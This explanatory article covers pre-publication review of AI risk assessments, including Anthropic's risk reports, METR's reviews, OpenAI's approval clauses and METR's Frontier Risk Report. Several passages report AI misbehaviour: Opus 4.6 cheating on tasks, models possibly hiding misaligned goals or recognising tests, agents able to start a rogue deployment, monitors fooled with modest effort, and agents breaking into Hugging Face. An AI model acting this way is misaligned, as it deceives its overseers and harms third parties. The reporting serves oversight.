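# How AI risk assessments are reviewed before publication

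## The path from draft to publication

An AI risk assessment is a written judgment of how likely an AI system, or a company's use of AI, is to cause harm, and how severe that harm could be. Companies that build advanced AI models, outside testing organisations, government institutes and international panels of scientists all publish them. The assessments typically cover how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, how well it can break into computer networks, and how likely it is to act against its developer's intentions. Most readers cannot repeat the tests behind an assessment, so they depend on the published text.

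Other people read drafts of an AI risk assessment before it is published. Some may only comment, some may correct or delete passages, and some may prevent publication. This process is generally called pre-release review, where "release" means the release of the assessment.

### Reviewing an assessment and testing a model

Reviewers of an AI risk assessment read the document and the evidence behind it, and they don't need to use the model. This differs from what people in the AI industry call "pre-release" or "pre-deployment" testing, in which testers give a model questions and tasks before the public can use it and record what it does. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists such testing among its main tasks. In October 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute's scientists were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

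Obstructing testing requires withholding the model. The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, mentioned reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was over. Without access to those models, the testers would have had no results to publish. A company with a right to refuse publication can allow the tests and still keep the results from readers.

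Some work falls close to the line between review and testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a "methodology review" for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and train further. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model towards dangerous uses to estimate how dangerous a malicious person could make it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to examine its methods and results. Over several weeks, they recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for declining the others. This was review because the experts judged evidence OpenAI had produced, although it came early enough to change the experiments. OpenAI also does testing, in which it invites specialists to try a model on problems from their own field and rate its answers.

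### Who writes the assessments

When a developer releases a new model, it writes and publishes a system card that reports the model's tests, safeguards and risk conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, covers subjects from biological weapons to the model's behaviour when it operates a computer. Its summary includes one sentence on the results of outside tests of the model's AI research ability.

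A risk report is a long document in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a stated risk is at a stated level. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument in the chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, two of which rest on four narrower claims each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, adds that these reports should reflect the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

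An assessor is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the developer's models or judges its evidence. The developer is called the assessed company. METR, a US non-profit, published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. METR's *Featured Research* also lists reviews of developers' own risk reports. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it free access to their models.

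The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a US counterpart, CAISI, within the Department of Commerce. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduces the institute's first public overview of the field, based on two years of its tests.

International panels mostly synthesise other people's research. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led 100 experts on the report, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

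### One report, stage by stage

Suppose a non-profit assessor has tested an unreleased model on forty simulated company networks. The model broke into fourteen of them, and the assessor concludes that it would give real help to criminals with modest skills. The developer gave the assessor access under a non-disclosure agreement and described, in confidence, a monitoring system that it expects to catch such misuse.

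The researchers who ran the tests write the draft and control all of its wording at this stage. They know better than any later reader which statements come from their own tests and which they accepted from the developer without checking, such as the claim that the monitoring works. If they do not mark the difference in the draft, later readers may find it hard to tell them apart.

**Internal review.** Colleagues who took no part in the tests read the draft next. They check the calculations and ask whether forty simulated networks can support a conclusion about real ones. They can require a rewrite, and the organisation's director can shelve the report. AI developers also review their drafts internally, and can use an AI model as a reviewer. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 reread the misalignment chapter of its August 2026 risk report before publication, with access to internal messages,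 confidential documents and code, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The company printed the model's criticisms in the report.

**Accuracy check.** The assessor now sends the draft to the developer for an accuracy check, which covers only factual mistakes. The developer's staff find a wrong version number and a faulty setting that cut the model's answers short in six of the tests. Repeating those tests may well raise the number of break-ins, so correcting a fact can hurt the company that offers the correction. The staff also object to the phrase "broke into", because in three networks the model got past the login page but found nothing of value. People could disagree about whether this is a factual mistake or a dispute about wording, and in an accuracy check the assessor decides. The assessor could instead have sent a courtesy draft, which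 gives the company notice and time to prepare a public response, but no right to approve the text.

**Outside review.** An academic who studies network security and a researcher from another testing organisation also read the draft. They may say that the simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones, or that the results do not fully support the conclusion. They can recommend changes but not require them. Their opinion carries more weight if they are allowed to publish it, as METR (2026) did after reading Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

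**Redaction.** Redaction is the removal of text from the public version of a document that some reviewers saw in full. The assessor's security specialist wants to cut the description of how the model got into the networks, since criminals could copy it. The developer asks to remove everything about its monitoring system. Anthropic gives training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of what it redacts from its own risk reports. Deletions can change how readers interpret a report. Without the passage on monitoring, for example, nobody outside can judge whether the warning about criminals is too strong. An assessor may therefore publish a redaction summary statement, in which it tells readers whether the cuts removed anything important to its conclusions.

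**Sign-off.** The director of the imagined non-profit gives final consent to publish. The developer must also consent if its contract includes an approval right, which lets it block publication by withholding consent. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that contain such a right, and it says it reviews and approves assessors' publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. Government bodies need clearance, or sign-off from officials or other departments, before they publish.

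The assessor and the developer agree on an embargo that keeps the report private until the day the model goes on sale. A few journalists receive it a day early under the same embargo so they can prepare their articles, but they have no say over its contents. Sometimes a recipient asks for a private document to be published. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that UK AISI briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham by letter on the growing risks of AI, and that he then asked the institute to make the letter public.

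**Correction.** A month later a student notices that the assessor counted one network twice in the published report. Only the assessor can amend it, either by replacing the file without comment or by dating and explaining the change. Anthropic (2026) did the latter with its scaling policy. Readers had pointed out that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress could also refer to the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic reworded the passage and logged the change. Outside reviewers who gave an opinion on the earlier text may have to review the new version. METR (2026) committed to doing so if changes to the public version of an Anthropic risk report materially affected its opinions.

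Real procedures skip some of these stages and combine others. OpenAI, for example, checks assessors' drafts for accuracy and confidentiality in the same review. The order of the stages matters most for redaction. Outside reviewers need to read the draft before it is redacted to judge the cuts, because the redacted version gives them no more information than the public has.

### Seeing, changing and stopping a draft

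The word "reviewer" can mean a journalist with an early copy or a company lawyer who can block a report. Reviewers differ in their power to see a draft, change it or stop its publication.

The value of seeing a draft before publication depends on what else the reviewer receives. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR could draw on an earlier review in which it had received five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer given only the text and two days to study it would have far less information for judging it.

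Reviewers differ in how much power they have to change a draft. Some can only send comments, which the authors may ignore, though this is more awkward when the authors are expected to answer each one. Others can require a specific wording or a deletion.

The right to approve a report is the most direct power to stop its publication, but delay can have the same effect. If the assessor has promised to wait for the developer's comments and the agreement sets no deadline, the developer can withhold comments until the model described in the report is out of date.

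There are good reasons to let some people read a draft without letting them change or block it. The clearest case is the assessed company. The assessor needs the company's staff to read the draft because they know things about the model that nobody else knows. But they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable conclusion, so the assessor has reason to keep control of the wording. An independent academic has no such stake, but she isn't responsible for the report, so it would be odd for her to dictate its conclusions. A minister may need to know the findings a day before the public does, which justifies giving him an early copy but not letting him edit it.

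A company whose only formal right is to refuse consent to publication can still influence the text in practice. It can offer consent on the condition that a passage is removed, and the assessor must then choose between a shorter report and no report. Control over who reviews a report also matters, even though it doesn't change the text directly. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company from outside its management, has been able to request outside review of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's policy history.

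### Leaks, errors and attribution

How these powers are shared out affects what leaks, which errors survive and who answers for what.

A leak occurs when confidential text or facts reach people the authors did not mean to inform. Every additional reader could forward the draft, but a careful reader may also notice a dangerous detail before it is published.

Errors in a draft include wrong figures, weak inferences and missing facts. Reviewers with different knowledge tend to notice different errors, which is the usual argument for having several reviewers. A reviewer can also introduce an error, for instance by persuading the authors to soften a conclusion that the evidence supports.

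Attribution means showing who is responsible for a statement and whose evidence it rests on. Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. He presented this as UK AISI's conclusion and included the institute's warning that it remained "highly uncertain", as quoted in CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Without the source, his listeners would have had to take the conclusion as his own, and without the warning they would have thought it more certain than the institute did.

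A measure that helps with one of these problems can make another worse. If the imagined assessor shows its draft to ten more specialists, they will probably find more mistakes, but there will also be ten more copies that could be lost. Cutting the description of the break-in method keeps it from criminals, but it also removes part of the evidence for the conclusion and prevents independent experts from finding a flaw in the test. The developer's comments may correct real mistakes, but if the assessor also adopts the developer's wording, it appears under the assessor's name and the public cannot tell who wrote it. The assessor could publish every comment with its author's name, but reviewers might then write less frankly, and a detailed comment on the monitoring system would reveal the information that the developer had asked the assessor to remove.

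## How a developer's own risk report is reviewed

When an AI company reports on the risks of its own models, its employees write, check and approve the draft. Outsiders usually read the draft only if the company invites them. Anthropic describes its procedure in detail in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026.

### Sign-off inside the company

Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its specialists in each subject do the assessments and write the draft. Other employees then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and for claims that need more evidence, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders to do the same. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what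 the company will do with the models. The internal critics cannot stop the report, but their criticism makes it hard for the executives to claim later that they weren't told about a problem.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. However, they must explicitly approve it themselves if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that a company's models are acceptable because competitors' models already create much of the danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. The extra step makes sense because the argument becomes easier to make as the rest of the industry becomes more careless.

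At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report. Before July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to share it with all staff with regular clearance, but the company decided some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely as it grew. Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

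OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a standing committee of leaders from different parts of the company, is responsible for challenging its risk assessments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI explained when it updated the framework that the group reads reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it also has sections on input from outside experts and on who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) said when it published this document in May 2026 that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

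Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own governance bodies likewise decide whether the argument for a model's safety is adequate. At all three companies, the people who make the final decision also have commercial reasons to release the model.

### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic says it is working towards having outsiders regularly and publicly review its risk reports. For now, it has promised a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

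Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to be speeding up AI progress to roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress in one. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

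Outside review is required only when both conditions apply, so neither a heavily redacted report on a weaker model nor an openly published report on a very strong one requires it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the capability condition "a very high bar". Anthropic also decides whether a model has reached it, and outsiders may read the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The Trust can request a review even when the two conditions don't apply, although that review may stay private.

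The policy also limits who can review. Reviewers need to understand how safety tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it believes it is in training. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the work and their superiors must not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

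Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved the report, so an outside objection may come too late to influence the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this. Reviewers must keep confidential information private but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review.

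### The pilot of 2025

Anthropic tried outside review before its policy required any. In October 2025 it published a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own aims would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its policy then required a full argument on misalignment once a model crossed a capability threshold. No Anthropic model had reached that threshold, and Anthropic wrote the report as practice.

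The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began. It covered nine ways the model might make a catastrophe more likely, such as weakening safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

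Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR reviewed the argument. Both saw evidence that the report left out and asked for changes over several rounds. Anthropic published both reviews alongside the report.

METR's official review began on 20 August 2025, when a small team received a draft that included the proposed redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also received sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, another testing organisation, about what Apollo had observed in an early version of Opus 4. METR also saw a draft of the internal review, which probably saved time but may have drawn METR's attention to problems that Anthropic's staff had already noticed.

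METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the reviewers needed to be true. The company said whether it could confirm each one and briefly explained its answer. One of the ten main items was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its performance on dangerous abilities. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning, which researchers read to see what the model is trying to do, would look more innocent than it was. METR could publish the checklist but not the answers.

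A company could fill in such a checklist wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. METR therefore asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR was free to contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, which is weak support for ten assumptions. That person's account did not substantially conflict with the company's.

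The written questions achieved more. Anthropic had first answered that its training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may simply learn not to write them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had no data of its own on this point, and the evidence came from data that Anthropic already had but had not examined closely enough.

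On other points, METR had to rely on what it was told. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had increased from earlier models to Opus 4. METR also asked whether any employee had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage risks.

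Both documents changed considerably in two months. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and seventeen minor issues, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. On METR's scale, a significant issue adds real uncertainty to a claim but does not affect the report's main conclusion. A critical issue would put that conclusion in doubt, and METR found none.

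METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low, but it mainly disputed the claim that the model could not hide its reasoning. METR found this claim plausible for complex tasks, but argued that a model might be able to conceal a bad aim or recognise that it was being tested without reasoning in writing. Training could make such behaviour almost instinctive. In that case, good results in Anthropic's alignment tests would be less reassuring than the company believed. METR also criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data, which might be easy at a company that took no precautions.

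The internal reviewers also endorsed the overall conclusion but doubted parts of the argument. The team that wrote the report did not accept every criticism. Anthropic thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but it chose to publish because the subject was timely. It also said the exercise had led to changes in its practices, including training changes meant to make the model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

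### Two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

The report on Claude Opus 4.6 was also voluntary, in the sense that Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold that would require one. But Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

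METR began its official review the next day, when a redacted version of the report was already public and customers were using the model. The review could still change later versions of the report, but it was too late to influence the decision to release the model.

METR and Anthropic discussed the risk report in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document itself, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR reported no staff interviews this time. It sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised risk report on 3 March. The next day, METR sent Anthropic two reviews to check before publication, one of the report it had received on 11 February and one of the revision.

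METR graded fifteen claims in each review. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of them in the February version and seven in the March version. It still agreed or mostly agreed with fourteen of the fifteen, including the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. In both reviews, METR was uncertain about the remaining claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

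Part of the problem was that many of the tests used artificial scenarios. A model may behave better when it recognises a scenario as a test, and METR thought Anthropic had not studied this enough. METR also pointed to cheating it had found while measuring how long a task the models could complete. Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 attempts and Opus 4.5 in five, though METR warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way. The cheating did not amount to a dangerous hidden goal, but it suggested that the alignment tests might have missed other similar behaviour.

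METR also objected to how Anthropic had established the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noticed in the system card that five of them had originally answered differently. Three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, such as having misunderstood the question. But the follow-up could also have pressured them, and METR could not tell how much without a fuller description of it.

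What METR learned in private had mixed effects on its confidence. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments.

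Anthropic's revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the main possible source of dangerous goals, although other training stages could also produce them. The other was that the report did not state clearly enough, in testable terms, what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

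Anthropic could address most of the issues that disappeared by explaining or rewording its argument. The doubts about artificial tests and the staff survey remained because resolving them would take new experiments, which are hard to complete in a three-week review.

METR recommends that readers use the February review, because it describes the report as METR originally received it. If METR had published only its opinion of the revised text, readers would not have known that the first version had more problems.

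Anthropic had the right to veto both reviews because the two organisations were still piloting the procedure, but it did not use that right. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's, and said the change did not affect its major conclusions.

### Criticising a case and building one

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly for a reason of its own, which was that the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would have been less confident without that evidence. Anthropic did not have the evidence when it released the model, and a reviewer who read the report before release would not have it either.

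A reviewer can criticise a developer's case or build an independent one. A critic starts from the developer's list of dangers and checks whether the evidence supports each claim. An independent assessor decides which dangers matter, collects evidence on them and reaches a conclusion that doesn't rely on the developer's report. Criticising a report takes much less work, but even if every claim in it is well supported, the risk may be high because of something it doesn't discuss.

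A good critic can notice some omissions. METR pointed out that the Opus 4.6 report had dropped the 2025 pilot report's assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. If one were, the argument that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research there would be considerably weaker. METR noticed the omission because it had an earlier report to compare, and it would have had more trouble spotting a danger that none of Anthropic's reports had ever mentioned.

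METR came closer to an independent assessment in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR interviewed the company's researchers and had access to sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR could therefore form its own view of the speed of progress instead of only judging Anthropic's. It still depended on Anthropic for access, and most developers have not offered outsiders as much.

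### The methodology review for gpt-oss

OpenAI's methodology review for gpt-oss took place while the company could still change its experiments. OpenAI explained that the main question was whether further training could bring the model to the level it calls "High" in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches this level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI cannot take back copies of a model that anyone can download, so a mistake in the estimate would be hard to correct.

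The reviewers could ask whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous. This is the weak point of any experiment meant to find the worst case, because a half-hearted attempt makes the model look safer than it is. METR raised a similar worry about Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, but only after Anthropic had run them and published the results.

OpenAI published its reasons for declining some of the advice, so readers can judge whether a criticism or the company's answer is more convincing. METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report show which issues METR dropped after the revision, but readers have to guess why Anthropic left the others unresolved. It would be best to publish both the reviewers' own text and the company's reply to each point, because a company that summarises advice it rejected could make that advice sound weaker than it was, even without meaning to.

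### Proposals to make outside review compulsory

Anthropic and OpenAI had these reviews done voluntarily. Several laws and proposals would make them mandatory. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. In California, SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. In Britain, a House of Commons committee discussed independent verification in its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026.

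The US government has so far encouraged companies to regulate themselves. In September 2026, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stricter law that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would carry out compulsory tests, and regulators could block a model if they considered its risks unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

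That last proposal addresses a weakness of annual audits. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and can release several models in a year, so an auditor who comes once a year would examine many decisions long after the company made them. An evaluator inside the company could raise an objection in time for the company to act on it. But an evaluator who works alongside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions.

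Some of Amodei's critics doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches his public position. A draft federal bill attributed to the company leaked in October 2026. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi described the bill as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that it was better than no new law, given how much state law it would displace. The exact wording of such a federal law would determine whether it cancelled a state audit requirement like the one in Illinois. In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei cited Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, as evidence of the company's good faith.

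A common objection to compulsory review is that it is too expensive. Reviewers need answers from the people who know the models best, and a large company can spare those staff more easily than a small one. Anthropic, which favours third-party oversight in principle, suggests that one analysis could cover a whole category of models and that the rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A careful company should also do some of the work anyway. For example, Anthropic needed to know how its training had affected the model's written reasoning, whether or not METR asked.

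A shortage of qualified reviewers may be a more serious obstacle. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review and describes its own approach as an experiment. If a law required dozens of audits next year, some would probably go to firms that know little about AI, and a superficial audit could make a weak report look reliable. Supporters can reply that nobody will train auditors until there is steady demand for them, and that a start date of 2028 leaves some time to prepare. Companies can also divide a report among several reviewers, as Anthropic's policy has expressly allowed since July 2026, so that a biologist doesn't have to judge the chapter on misalignment.

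An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, especially if the company can hire someone else the following year. METR avoids this by taking no payment, but donations may not be enough to fund compulsory audits of a whole industry. A regulator could collect a fee from developers and choose the auditors itself, so that an auditor would not lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. The Trust's power to approve Anthropic's reviewers is a weaker safeguard.

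## What happens when the assessed company reviews an outsider's report

An outside assessor that writes its own report on an AI developer usually has to show the developer a draft. To test an unreleased model or read internal documents, the assessor first signs a non-disclosure agreement, which gives the developer some control over what the assessor can later publish, though how much varies. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the company could refuse publication altogether. In two investigations in 2026, METR agreed to give developers narrower powers over its text, but it still could not publish everything it knew.

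### OpenAI's approval clauses

The excerpts come from OpenAI's agreements with organisations that test its models before release. Under these terms, assessors may use their results for research, teaching and academic publication if the use is not commercial, they do not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and they submit the text to OpenAI and get its written approval before publishing.

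The contract's definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's non-public models, everything those models produce, anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract itself. Taken literally, this definition would require an assessor to get permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had a right to approve the assessor's report.

A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the assessor's proposed publication date. Suppose the imagined assessor from the first section, whose tested model broke into fourteen of forty simulated networks, had signed this contract. Until the model is released, that result is OpenAI's confidential information, even though the assessor designed and ran the tests and counted the results. After the release, the result is no longer confidential on the ground that it came from a non-public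 model. But the assessor still needs written approval for its text, and another excerpt treats its work as confidential in any case.

The definition also applies to versions and snapshots of a model. OpenAI gives some assessors early snapshots, and it may train a model further before selling it. It also provides "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, so that assessors can see what a model could do without its safeguards. If OpenAI never releases the version an assessor tested, the results stay confidential even after the public version launches. The assessor could repeat its forty tests on the public version, but safeguards might hide the ability it wanted to measure. It also couldn't tell readers how the two versions differed.

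A third excerpt is less restrictive. It calls the assessor a "Researcher" instead of a "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different kind of agreement. It exempts results published in non-commercial research from confidentiality if they come from a publicly available version of the model. An assessor bound only by this clause could publish such results without asking OpenAI. Confidentiality also ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then newer models will probably have replaced the one in the report.

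Several assessors have published after OpenAI reviewed their work, including METR and the security company Irregular on GPT-5, and Apollo Research on an earlier model, o1. OpenAI says it reviews reports for accuracy and confidentiality, but the excerpts do not limit its refusals to those grounds. They set no deadline for its answer, so it could delay a report until the model was out of date. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

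Shortly before OpenAI published the excerpts, METR had needed the company's approval to publish a post of its own. In that post, from October 2025, METR described its part in the methodology review of gpt-oss, for which it had made 17 recommendations within limits that OpenAI set. METR (2025) stated at the top that its non-disclosure agreement had required it to submit the post to OpenAI for review and approval. Readers can learn from such a note that the company could have blocked the text, but not whether the company changed it.

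### The Frontier Risk Report

By November 2025, METR was planning to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a public report on the industry (METR, 2025). If every company had a right to approve that report, any one of them could stop METR from publishing its conclusions about all the others.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored it and how quickly it was improving.

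METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish, and it could have facts removed or made anonymous. METR wrote the public report only after this. It sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before planned publication. The companies sent comments, and METR made minor corrections and added some information.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to shut down. A company that disliked this conclusion could withhold facts about itself, but had no right to alter the conclusion or block the report.

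Some of the companies' influence did not depend on a contract. METR said that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it objected to deletions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, although a regulator would particularly want to know which company had the weakest safeguards. A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

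The companies let some unflattering findings be published. In a separate exercise proposed by an Anthropic employee, a METR researcher worked inside the company and tried to get past its monitoring of AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, as they might cover an AI model's reasoning. METR first discussed some of these results in the Frontier Risk Report.

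### The silent exit

METR also let a company leave the pilot for any reason, without a public announcement, up until the company approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

Letting companies leave an assessment before publication can bias the public findings even if every published sentence is true. Suppose ten companies join an assessment and four have seriously inadequate monitoring. Two of those four leave after reading their private reports. One of the other six also leaves, because its lawyers are worried about trade secrets. The public report then covers seven companies, two of them with inadequate monitoring. Readers will conclude that the problem affects 29 per cent of companies, when it affects 40 per cent of those that METR examined.

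If the assessor announced that three companies had left, readers would know that between two and five of the ten companies had the problem. They could not work this out if they thought only seven had joined. But in an industry with so few large developers, people might easily guess who had left and assume the worst, even about the company with nervous lawyers. That risk might stop companies from joining.

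Being able to withdraw silently also gives companies bargaining power. An assessor that wants to describe the whole industry loses evidence each time a company withdraws, so it has a reason to keep participants content. METR cited the exit option as one example of how its need for good relationships shaped the pilot, but it did not accuse any company of threatening to leave.

None of the four companies named in the first report used the option to leave before publication, but readers cannot tell whether another company joined and left. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Repeating the exercise should make departures easier to notice, because people will ask questions if a company from the first report is missing from the second. A company that left during its first assessment would still go unnoticed unless the assessor published the list of participants before starting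 work.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August.

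OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. METR had proposed similar questions for such investigations the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the security test had contributed to the behaviour.

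The agreement left out several other questions that were in METR's proposal. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident.

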